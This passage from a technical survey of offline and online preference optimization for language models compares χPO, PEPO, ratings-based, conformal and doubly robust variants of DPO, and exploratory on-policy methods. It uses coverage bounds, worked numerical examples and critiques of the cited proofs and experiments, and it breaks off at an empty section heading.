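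Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the average of $\hat r$ under $\pi$ minus the mixed penalty, with $\hat r$ shifted so that it agrees with the true reward on average over the reference policy. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi_c)$,

$$J_0(\pi_c)-J_0(\hat\pi)\le\big[J_0(\pi_c)-\hat J(\pi_c)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J_0(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the method undervalues the comparator. It is at most the reward error $\epsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}$ plus the comparator's penalty, which is of order $\beta C^{\pi_c}$. The second bracket is how much the method overvalues the policy it returns. By the change of measure, and leaving out the KL part of the penalty, which can only help, it is at most

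$$\epsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}-\frac\beta2\big(C^{\hat\pi}-1\big)\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}+\frac\beta2.$$

The inequality holds for every value of $C^{\hat\pi}$, so the bound does not depend on the learned policy's unknown coverage. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.001$, for example, the overestimate reaches its maximum of about 0.05 at $C^{\hat\pi}=100$. At $C^{\hat\pi}=10{,}000$, the possible reward error is 1, but the penalty is 5. A KL penalty grows too slowly with coverage to offset the reward error in this way.

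A smaller $\beta$ reduces the comparator's penalty but increases the term $\epsilon^2/(2\beta)$, which is the trade-off in the theorem. (The printed proof assumes that the KL divergence never exceeds the chi-squared divergence. Always answering $a_0$ is a counterexample, with values of 0.69 and 0.5. The correct inequality, which the paper states elsewhere, has a factor of 2 and changes only the constants.)

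### The four-response example again

Suppose the data contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$, and both methods learn the wrong reward function, which gives $a_2$ a reward of 1. The table shows how often each policy answers $a_2$ and how much true reward it loses compared with always answering $a_0$.

| $\beta$ | DPO answers $a_2$ | DPO's loss | χPO answers $a_2$ | χPO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Over 99.9% | 0.50 | 4.9% | 0.024 |
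| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.13 | 0.1% | 0.19 |

Both methods use the same incorrect reward and differ only in the link function. At $\beta=0.05$, the density ratio under χPO cannot exceed 21, so the probability of $a_2$ cannot rise above about 1%. DPO also reduces the probability of $a_0$, the best response in the data, from 50% to 4%, while χPO raises it to 99%. At $\beta=0.5$, however, χPO does worse than DPO because it stays too close to the reference policy.

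The result reverses if the guess about $a_2$ is right. At $\beta=0.05$, DPO's average reward would then be 0.98 and χPO's only 0.50. Pessimism protects against the worst case, so it is most valuable when a model's extrapolations are unreliable.

### Bounded implicit rewards

The limit $V$ matters more than the short list of assumptions suggests. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probability 49.95% each and $y_3$ 0.1%, and the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$, which are equally good. A policy that gives $y_3$ half the time and splits the rest evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$ keeps the density ratios of those two responses equal to each other. It therefore has exactly the same χPO loss as the reference policy, so the loss alone does not discourage $y_3$.

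This policy's density ratio on $y_3$ is 500, so at $\beta=0.05$ its implicit reward there is about 25 higher than on the other responses. The limit on implicit rewards therefore excludes the policy from a class with $V=2$, which allows $y_3$ a probability of at most about 4%. DPO's implicit reward for the same policy is only 0.35 higher on $y_3$, so the same limit would not exclude it.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the implicit rewards amounts to limiting every density ratio in the class to about $V/\beta$, which might seem to assume away the problem. They reply that the optimal policy under the mixed penalty satisfies this limit, whereas a class with equally small ratios could exclude the optimal policy under KL. This answers the theoretical objection, but the limit is difficult to apply to a language model. The clipping in the loss affects only pairs in the dataset, and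 Huang and colleagues concede in an appendix that enforcing the limit would require checking all pairs of responses.

The same appendix offers an alternative that avoids $V$. It fits a separate reward model, whose outputs are easy to bound, and trains the policy with reinforcement learning and the penalty

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

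The smoothing weight $\eta$ caps the fraction at $1/\eta$, so one extreme response cannot make the penalty impossible to estimate. The theorem has the same dependence on the comparator's coverage, plus errors from the finite number of prompts and imperfect optimization. The method requires the sampling and reinforcement learning that DPO was meant to avoid.

### The summarization test

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR with Pythia-1b. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with reference summaries for 512 prompts. The table gives the average win rate and its standard error over three random seeds.

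| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In the standard setting, $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, χPO and DPO are indistinguishable. χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, where DPO deteriorates badly. χPO is therefore much less sensitive to poor settings, but its best result is hardly better than DPO's. The comparison at $\beta=0.005$ also exaggerates the difference, because the same $\beta$ gives a stronger penalty under χPO, and few developers would choose so small a value for DPO.

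The implementation departs from the theorem as well. Density ratios of whole responses made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used a more general link,

$$\tilde\phi(z)=z^\alpha+\gamma\log z,$$

and limited the exponent in the computation of $z^\alpha$ to at most 20. They searched over $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for χPO, with no corresponding search for DPO. Their list of settings suggests that five of the six χPO results, including the 56.5% and the 51.6%, used $\alpha=\frac14$. That gives a softer penalty than chi-squared, under which the largest density ratio can grow like the fourth power of $R/\beta$. Huang and colleagues state that this penalty also has a single-policy guarantee, with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

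The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence for penalties stronger than KL, though it covers only one task and one small model. The earlier experiments on handwritten digits also support stronger penalties, but they had only ten possible responses.

### When another model wrote the responses

The χPO penalty measures distance from the reference policy, so it represents uncertainty only if that policy also generated the data. If the reference policy gives a response half the time but the dataset never contains it, a policy that always gives that response has a density ratio of only 2, so the penalty is small even though the response has never been compared with anything. The supervised method's theorem handles this case better in principle, because its coverage coefficient is defined using the data distribution.

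A moderate mismatch is less serious. If the reference policy gives no response more than $K$ times as often as the data distribution $\mu$ does, then

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]\le K\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

so the squared reward error in the proof grows by at most a factor of $K$. For long responses from unrelated models, however, $K$ can be astronomically large. The TL;DR test itself falls outside the theorem, since people collected those comparisons years before Pythia existed. Methods that drop the assumption of known data need a penalty that does not rely on the reference policy to indicate which responses the labelers saw.

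## Pessimism when the data distribution is unknown

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses. This assumption is false for datasets such as UltraFeedback, so a learner needs another way to identify unreliable rewards.

### A penalty that points the wrong way

Barla and colleagues use three responses to show how the mismatch can defeat χPO:

| Response | Average reward | Data distribution | Reference policy |
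|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 0.025% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 93% | 0.025% |
| 3 | 1 | 3% | 99.95% |

The best policy always gives response 2, and the data cover it almost perfectly, with an average density ratio of $1/0.93\approx1.08$. But χPO measures coverage relative to the reference policy, which makes response 2 look almost unseen. With $\beta=0.001$, as in the simulation, the χPO penalty would limit the probability of response 2 to about 12% even if the learner knew every reward exactly. DPO also failed in the simulation, but its failure came from overrating the rare responses 1 and 3. When the reference policy matched the data distribution, χPO did better than DPO.

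Barla and colleagues say that adding a supervised term to DPO also requires knowledge of the data distribution. This claim seems too strong, because the term needs only samples from a baseline policy, not their probabilities, and the responses in the dataset are such samples. In a finite tabular setting, the reward class can also be convex, as the method's theorem requires. The method's weakness is that its bound grows faster as coverage gets worse.

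### How PEPO works

Barla and colleagues instead propose pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), which trains several policies on different comparisons and penalizes responses on which the policies disagree. It has four steps.

1. Split the comparisons into $L$ disjoint subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy $\pi_\ell$ on each subset with a shifted DPO loss, $-\log\sigma\big(s_\ell(y_w)-s_\ell(y_l)+\lambda\big)$, where $s_\ell$ is the policy's implicit reward and $\lambda>0$.
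3. Combine the policies by taking the lowest normalized probability of each response:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y)\propto\min_\ell\ \pi_\ell(y)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell}.$$

4. Sample from $\pi_{\text{out}}$ by drawing a response from one member and accepting it with probability $\min_\ell\pi_\ell(y)e^{-\zeta_\ell}$ divided by that member's own probability for it.

The shift $\lambda$ makes each member more cautious because a smaller reward gap then fits the same labels. In the theory, $\lambda$ depends on the pair and changes the fitted preference from wins divided by $n$ to wins divided by $n+2$. A response that won 3 of 4 comparisons gets a fitted preference of 50% instead of 75%, so its estimated reward gap falls to zero. A response that won 75 of 100 gets 73.5%, and its estimated reward gap falls only from 1.10 to 1.02.

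Implicit rewards have an arbitrary zero, so step 3 has to put the members on a common scale before comparing them. It does this using $\zeta_\ell$, the average of $\log(\pi_\ell/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. With this correction, $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is exactly the RLHF optimum for a reward function that gives each response its lowest estimate among the members.

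Suppose three members give the following probabilities to three responses, and every $\zeta_\ell$ is zero:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| Member 2 | 40% | 56% | 4% |
| Member 3 | 38% | 16% | 46% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Minimum | 38% | 16% | 4% |
| PEPO (minimum, rescaled) | 66% | 28% | 7% |

A and B have the same average probability, but PEPO gives A more than twice as much as B because the members agree about A. Two members give B a high probability and one gives it a low one, and PEPO bases B's probability on the low one. The minimums add up to 58%, which is also the share of draws that the sampler accepts, so each response takes 1.7 draws on average, and would take more if the members disagreed more.

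The sampler needs an adjustment that is missing from the paper. If a member has made the responses in the other subsets less likely on average, its $\zeta_\ell$ is negative and the acceptance probability can exceed 1. Dividing all acceptance probabilities by a large enough constant fixes this but increases the number of rejections.

### A guarantee for finite tables

Barla and colleagues state a single-policy guarantee only for finite tables, in which the learner has a separate value for every response to every prompt. It does not cover neural networks that share parameters across responses. Let there be $S$ prompts and $A$ possible responses, with true rewards between 0 and $R$. With $L=\lceil\tfrac72\log(SA^2/\delta)\rceil$ members, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator $\pi_c$ satisfies

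$$J(\pi_c)-J(\pi_{\text{out}})\lesssim\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_c}\,e^{R}SA^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\ \ \frac{C^{\pi_c}_\infty\,e^{R}SA^2\log(1/\delta)}{\beta n}\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R$. Here $J$ includes the KL penalty, and both coverage coefficients use the true data distribution, which the algorithm never needs to know. Nor does it need to know the coefficients, whereas χPO needs them to reach a bound of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}/n}$. In exchange, PEPO's bound grows faster with the number of responses.

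For one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, the formula requires 19 ensemble members. For the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, it requires about 7,600, and the factor $A^2$ makes the bound useless anyway. Barla and colleagues used two to four members for language models. Under their theory, the best ensemble is the smallest that still ensures pessimism, since each extra member leaves less data for the others.

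Even for finite tables, the printed proof breaks down for responses that never appear in the data. It treats such a response as having the lowest possible reward, but the loss does not determine that reward. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ each have reward 1 and make up all the data, while $c$ has reward 0 and never appears. The reference policy gives $c$ 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. Labelers have no preference between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so with plenty of data every member can fit its subset by staying close to the reference. The members then agree, and PEPO outputs $c$ about 90% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, this scores 0.67 lower on the objective than splitting evenly between $a_1$ and $a_2$, a policy with a coverage coefficient of 1. According to the theorem, this gap should shrink to zero.

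One could repair this example by forcing every member to give uncompared responses the lowest allowed reward, but nobody can do that for all possible texts. The proof also fits each pair's reward gap separately, although under a single policy the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A corrected proof may well exist, at least for responses that appear often enough in every subset.

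Ensembles detect uncertainty only where their members disagree. In the earlier example with short, medium and long responses, labelers never compared the rambling long one, so every subset of the data would lack those comparisons. If the adapters started from the same model, they would all extrapolate in the same direction and overrate that response. Adapters trained on different prompts may extrapolate differently, and their disagreement would then indicate uncertainty even about unseen text, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

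### PEPO on language models

Barla and colleagues trained PEPO on UltraFeedback, implementing each member as a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights (0.5% to 1.5% of the model's size) on top of a frozen model that all the members share. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for every pair and found that other values made little difference. They then used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare each trained model's answers with those of its starting model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the win rate at each method's best epoch.

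| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B parameters | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B parameters | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

Plain DPO improved for a few epochs and then deteriorated on every model Barla and colleagues tried, including Zephyr-7B. With two ensemble members for the 7B models or three for Llama, PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off. The 7B models got worse with more than two members. Barla and colleagues also trained the 34-billion-parameter model Yi and report that PEPO still performed convincingly. They plot Yi's win rates but don't tabulate them, and the comparison with χPO and the supervised term covers only the two smaller models in the table.

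Exact sampling was impractical. As training continued, the members disagreed more about whole responses and the acceptance rate fell toward zero. The sampler often used up its limit of about 16 attempts, and evaluating the 8B model took roughly 80 hours on an A100 GPU. For the results above, Barla and colleagues therefore applied the minimum to each token instead of each response. This requires a pass through every adapter at each step but no rejections, and evaluation took 1.25 hours. An appendix extends the theory to this variant but does not bound the estimation error, which may grow with the length of the response. Training requires no more computation than DPO, because each member is trained on only its share of the data. With four GPUs in parallel, an epoch took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6.

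The gains over χPO are larger than the reported standard errors, but those errors reflect variation between prompts, and each method was trained with only one seed. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from pessimism. To reduce rejections, Barla and colleagues tried replacing the minimum with the members' average probability minus $\eta$ times their standard deviation. The theory allows $\eta=\sqrt{L-1}$, or 1.4 for three members, but they used 0.1, which is close to a plain average. This version had a higher win rate than the token-level minimum and needed only about 1.2 attempts per answer. Averaging several models often helps for reasons unrelated to pessimism, so an ensemble with $\eta=0$ would be the natural control.

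### Ratings, calibration and double robustness

Three other methods use different information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* adds numerical ratings to the comparisons. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, set aside some comparisons to calibrate the uncertainty of the others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate the data distribution and use a preference model to correct for errors in the estimate.

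| Method | What replaces the response probabilities | Policies the data must cover |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | Disagreement between models trained on separate subsets | The comparator, in finite tables |
| Rating DPO (RDPO) | A rating gap for every comparison | Every policy in the class |
| LatentCP-DPO | Held-out comparisons from the same distribution | Every policy in the class, through reward differences |
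| Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) | An estimated data distribution and an estimated preference model, one of them correct | Every policy in the class |

**Ratings.** RDPO uses the rating gap as a margin in the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\right).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the rating, and a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in it. If a judge rated the winner far above the loser, the policy has to separate them by more. With a suitable $\beta_1$, the error is of order

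$$\sqrt{C_{\max}\,\min\{\epsilon_{\text{DPO}}^2,\ \epsilon_{\text{rating}}^2\}},$$

where the two $\epsilon^2$ terms are the mean squared errors in reward gaps from comparisons and from ratings. Accurate ratings reduce the error on the data, but $C_{\max}$, the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class, still multiplies it. A second theorem needs coverage of the optimal policy alone, but it adds a chi-squared penalty and assumes that the reference policy generated the data. Ratings therefore do not replace knowledge of the data distribution.

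Ratings can increase the need for coverage. If the ratings are correct, the best RDPO policy is the RLHF optimum with a penalty of $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$. The experiments used $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$, which gives a penalty of 0.05, so the policy can move further from the reference than DPO's would.

Ratings can avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range because they measure even large reward gaps directly. A variant called ML-RDPO adds a squared error between the implicit reward gap and the rating gap to the DPO loss. If ratings have independent Gaussian noise of variance $V$, this replaces a factor of $e^RR^2$ inside the square root with $R^2+V$ whenever that is smaller. For $R=4$ and $V=1$, the factor falls from 874 to 17.

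RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six tests (three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on two benchmarks) and came second or third in the others. The competing methods included DPO, IPO and several that also use ratings. When the experimenters swapped the two scores in up to 30% of the training pairs, RDPO's performance barely fell at $\beta_1=0.1$ but fell quickly at $\beta_1=0.025$. The training data were again UltraFeedback, which is a favorable case because its ratings and comparisons come from the same GPT-4 scores and so agree by construction.

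LatentCP-DPO uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. Liu and colleagues first train a pilot DPO policy on part of the comparisons. They then measure the probability the pilot gives to the actual labels in a held-out part, and use these measurements to set a threshold. For a new pair, the prediction set contains every outcome whose probability under the pilot is above the threshold, which might be "the first response wins", "the second wins" or both. The set excludes the actual outcome at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, where $\gamma$ is the chosen error rate.

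The next step converts the set into a range of plausible reward gaps, with a second error rate $\alpha$ for the gaps. A final policy trains on new, unlabeled pairs to maximize its expected log-likelihood under the worst gap in each range. If the set for a pair contains only a win for the first response, the best policy prefers that response with probability $1-\gamma/\alpha$, provided $\gamma<\alpha/2$. This probability is 80% when $\gamma=0.06$ and $\alpha=0.3$. If the set contains both outcomes, the best implicit reward gap is zero.

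This caution can discard information. If labelers preferred one response 73% of the time in every pair, a set with an error rate of 6% would always have to contain both outcomes. The policy would learn nothing from the pairs, even with a true reward gap of 1 and unlimited unlabeled pairs. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the method has a bias that more unlabeled data cannot remove.

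Exchangeability replaces the assumption of known probabilities. It requires held-out and future comparisons to be interchangeable draws from the same distribution. The theory also requires a correct preference model and a reference policy with full support. But the calibration holds on average over pairs like those in the data, so it provides little information about responses the data lack. The bound on the final policy therefore includes a coefficient for how much errors in reward differences can grow from the data to any policy in the class.

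Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on prompts with six ranked responses each, for which 720 rankings are possible. At the same requested error rates, the method's prediction sets were 2.8% smaller on average than DPO's, so its estimates of uncertainty were slightly sharper. Accuracy on pairs was practically unchanged, at 66.6% against 66.5%.

**Double robustness.** Xu and colleagues estimate how often a policy $\pi$ would beat a random response from the data distribution $\mu$ (which they call the reference policy). One could ask a fitted preference model $\hat g$, but its errors would carry over. One could instead reweight the observed labels by $\pi/\hat\mu$, where $\hat\mu$ is an estimate of $\mu$, for example from a model fine-tuned on the responses in the dataset. Their estimator combines the two. For a comparison of $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $z=1$ if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, it computes

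$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_i)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\mu(y_1)}-\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\hat\mu(y_2)}\right)\big(z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big),$$

and averages the result over the dataset. The second part uses the preference model's mistakes on real labels to correct the first.

Suppose a policy always answers A, which makes up half the data and wins 70% of the time against a random response from it. The preference model predicts 60%. If $\hat\mu(A)$ is correct, the correction adds the missing 10 points. If $\hat\mu(A)$ is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the correction is 25% too large and the estimate is 72.5%. The error of 2.5 points is the product of the 25% error in the correction and the preference model's 10-point error, so it is zero if either $\hat\mu(A)$ or the preference model is correct.

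For long responses, $\hat\mu$ is unlikely to be even roughly right. If it underestimates the probability of each of 200 tokens by 1%, the weight on the response is about 7.5 times too large. With the same preference model, the estimated win rate would be about 135%. Xu and colleagues clip large weights to avoid such results, but clipping brings back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove. Their bound for policy training also assumes that every policy in the class has a density ratio of at most a fixed constant relative to both $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$. This is a global coverage assumption, and the method adds no pessimism that could relax it.

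The estimator behaved as predicted on movie reviews written by a 125-million-parameter model. Its error became small as the data grew when either component was correct, but hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong. In training, DRPO clearly beat DPO and PPO on TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons against PPO and roughly tied with DPO, while a version with a more general preference model did best. For the summaries, $\hat\mu$ came from a model trained on a somewhat different dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch hurt DPO, which used the same model as its reference, but they did not repeat the test with a better-matched model.

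## Fresh samples as a substitute for coverage

Offline methods have to guard against responses that nobody compared. On-policy training can instead collect the missing comparisons by asking labelers to compare responses the current model produces.

Response C from the first example, which labelers had never compared with another response, shows how this changes the data. The reference policy produced C 1% of the time, but the policy trained on a mistaken reward produced it 64% of the time. If labelers now compare pairs of responses from that trained policy, about 46 of every 100 pairs set C against a different response, up from 2 of every 100 with the reference policy. The labels soon show that C is no better than B, and the next policy drops it.

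A response that the model overrates appears more often in the next batch, where labelers can correct the mistake. Underrated responses become rarer, so labelers may never see them.

### How coverage improves between rounds

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes the simplest method of this kind, on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of responses, labelers pick the better response in each pair, and DPO trains on the new batch alone. The reference policy in the loss stays the same in every round.

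The theory assumes policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(y)}$, where the features $\phi$ are fixed and have length at most 1. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the RLHF optimum, and let $\rho_k$ be the distance between the learned parameters and $\theta^*$ after $k$ rounds. Let $C(\rho)$ be the largest feature coverage coefficient for the optimum when the data come from a policy whose parameters are within $\rho$ of $\theta^*$. Then $C(0)=1$, and $C(\rho)\le e^{2\rho}$ for all $\rho$.

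A batch of $n$ comparisons determines reward gaps to within about $1/\sqrt n$ on the responses the current policy produces. Dividing by $\beta$ turns this into an error in $\theta$, and coverage carries the error over to the optimal policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, one round gives

$$\rho_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(\rho_k)}{\beta^2n}.$$

A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Offline training lacks this feedback because every comparison comes from the starting policy, so the coefficient stays at $C(\rho_0)$. The paper's lower bound for offline learning implies that reducing the distance to $\varepsilon$ takes at least about $C(\rho_0)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case.

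For example, let $\beta=0.2$ and $\rho_0=5$, and suppose coverage is as bad as the bound allows, $C(\rho)=e^{2\rho}$. With 88,000 comparisons per round, the formula gives:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

After four rounds and 352,000 comparisons, every response's probability is within 4% of its optimal value. Offline training would need about 55 million comparisons to reach a distance of 0.02.

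In general, the theorem requires batches of about $C(\rho_0)$ or $1/(\beta\varepsilon)^2$ comparisons, whichever is larger, and about $\log(\rho_0/\varepsilon)$ rounds. The total number of comparisons therefore scales with the coverage coefficient times a logarithm, instead of times $1/\varepsilon^2$. This advantage disappears if a rough answer is enough, since both methods need about $C(\rho_0)$ comparisons to learn anything.

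Equal batches also use more comparisons than necessary. The first batch must be large because coverage is poor, and the last must be large for precision, but those between can be small. In the example, batches of 88,000, 3,700, 4,600 and 93,000 comparisons, about 190,000 in total, would bring the distance to 0.02.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Fresh samples reduce the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy, but the first batch must still be large enough for the initial coverage. With 22,000 comparisons per round in the example, the distance after the first round would still be 5, and by the same formula further rounds would not reduce it. If the initial coefficient were $10^{30}$, as it can be for long responses, the first batch would need about $10^{30}$ comparisons.

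The omitted constants also multiply the required batch size by at least $5\times10^{10}$ with 4,096 features, so the printed theorem explains a mechanism but cannot be used to choose a sample size. It applies only to linear softmax policies. In a network whose features change during training, a policy could get closer to the optimum on average while its coverage of some responses got worse.

Another assumption is that the optimal policy's responses vary in every feature direction. If the policy almost always gives the same response, two samples from it are usually identical, and comparing them provides no information. In the original two-response example at $\beta=0.1$, only about one pair in 2,750 sampled from the optimal policy contains both responses.

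Finally, fresh samples make up for missing coverage only if their labels follow the true preferences, which requires a reliable labeler, such as people or a program that checks answers. With an unreliable labeler, on-policy DPO converges to the labeler's preferences instead. Many developers use a reward model as the labeler because people are slow and expensive. If the reward model that overrates C also labels the new pairs, most of the 46 comparisons will favor C and reinforce the mistake.

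### Comparisons chosen in advance

The same paper proposes a sampler that removes the dependence on initial coverage. It uses a G-optimal design, which chooses measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction. In the example with short, medium and long responses, the design would have to include all three, because only the long response rambles and only comparisons that include it can reveal the weight of that feature.

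The method takes two rounds, each drawing half its samples from the current policy and half from the design. The design samples make the first-round estimate reasonably accurate in every feature direction, so the resulting policy covers the optimal policy well. The second round makes the estimate precise for the responses the optimal policy gives. With $d$ features, the method uses on the order of $d/(\beta\varepsilon)^2$ comparisons, however badly the starting policy covers the optimal policy. Here $\varepsilon$ measures errors only in directions that matter for the optimal policy.

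Developers can compute the design before training, but they need the features of every possible response to every prompt. This is feasible for a short list of candidate answers but impossible for free text. A practical version would have to search a limited pool of generated responses, so it could miss useful responses outside that pool.

### Good responses the model never tries

On-policy DPO explores passively, comparing only responses that the current policy produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail even with two possible responses. If the reference policy rarely gives the better one, with constant probability every policy in the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds scores at least 1/8 below the optimum on the KL-penalized objective. At $\beta=0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds, with one comparison per round. At $\beta=0.1$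 it is fewer than two, so the result matters only when the penalty is very weak. The result is consistent with the convergence theorem because that theorem requires a first batch large enough to contain the better response.

Their method, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are responses from the reference policy and $\alpha>0$. This is the supervised term from the pessimistic methods with its sign reversed. Since training minimizes the loss, the term discourages the policy from giving the reference policy's usual responses.

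The reversal replaces pessimism with optimism. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the bonus favors the one with the highest predicted reward. If the prediction is correct, the policy is good. Otherwise, the policy produces the overrated response, and labelers correct the error.

Suppose again that the reference policy gives C 1% of the time, that nobody has compared C, and that no log density ratio may exceed 5 in absolute value. Raising C to 99.3%, the most this limit allows, while keeping A and B in the same proportion, lowers the average log-probability of reference responses by 4.9. Nearly eliminating C lowers it by only 0.04. The global minimum is therefore the optimistic policy, which raises C to 99.3%, but if training starts with C below 1%, small steps lead toward abandoning C. In general, the XPO loss is not convex, and its guarantee assumes that training finds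 the global minimum.

Under that assumption, the best policy from $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum on the penalized objective by at most about

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}},\qquad C_{\text{cov}}=\min_\mu\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

for a single prompt, up to further logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and no policy's implicit reward exceeds $V$ in size. The class $\Pi$ must contain the optimal policy.

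The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures coverage by the best possible data distribution instead of the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the better of two responses with probability $e^{-50}$, the density ratio can reach $e^{50}$. Coverability is still at most 2, because a distribution that gives each response half the time covers both. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the initial model's coverage.

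For text, the usefulness of the bound depends on the policy class. Coverability is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives that response. A class of 17 policies therefore has a coverability of at most 17. The class of all policies has a coverability equal to the number of possible responses, so the bound becomes useless again.

XPO also changes how pairs are sampled, comparing a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. On-policy DPO takes both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues report that this usual choice can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

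### Few labels, many samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound that seems to contradict XPO's guarantee. They count two costs separately: how many responses the learner has rated, and how many it samples from a model. For linear softmax policies with enough features, a learner that rates only a small fraction of all possible responses must, in the worst case, draw at least about

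$$\min\left\{C_\infty,\ e^{1/(2\beta)}\right\}$$

samples, where $C_\infty$ is the largest density ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy. At $\beta=0.02$, the second term is about $7\times10^{10}$.

In the proof, the learner must find one good response among many. It can either sample from the reference policy until the good response appears or try different parameters until one of them makes that response likely. Both searches are long. If the reference policy produces the good response once in a million draws, the first search takes about a million draws. Best-of-N sampling similarly needs more draws when the coverage profile is poor.

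The two results are consistent because XPO's theorem bounds the number of labels, while the lower bound is on the number of samples. XPO needs few labels because its loss directs it toward informative responses, but minimizing that loss may require many samples. Foster and colleagues note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to minimize it in polynomial time, even for linear softmax policies. Their framework is somewhat restrictive because sampling a response reveals its features but not its probability, which a real language model also provides.

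They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses few labels and needs a number of samples that depends on coverage about as weakly as the lower bound permits. It first draws many pairs from the reference policy and requests ratings only for pairs whose feature differences are new. Then it repeatedly fits a reward, treats reward gaps in poorly measured directions as zero, and collects ratings for samples from the resulting policy. It gets those samples by drawing from the reference policy and rejecting most draws.

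For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of ratings needed is of order $d^2/(\beta\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$, regardless of coverage. Poor coverage instead increases the computation needed. Even after training, each answer takes about $C_\infty$ draws from the reference policy, or about 1,000 if the ratio is 1,000. A further theorem shows that methods that change only the training loss, such as XPO, cannot in general be efficient in both ratings and computation. Fresh labels can replace much of the information missing from a dataset, but the initial model still determines how hard it is to find good responses to label.

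### Online and offline training in experiments

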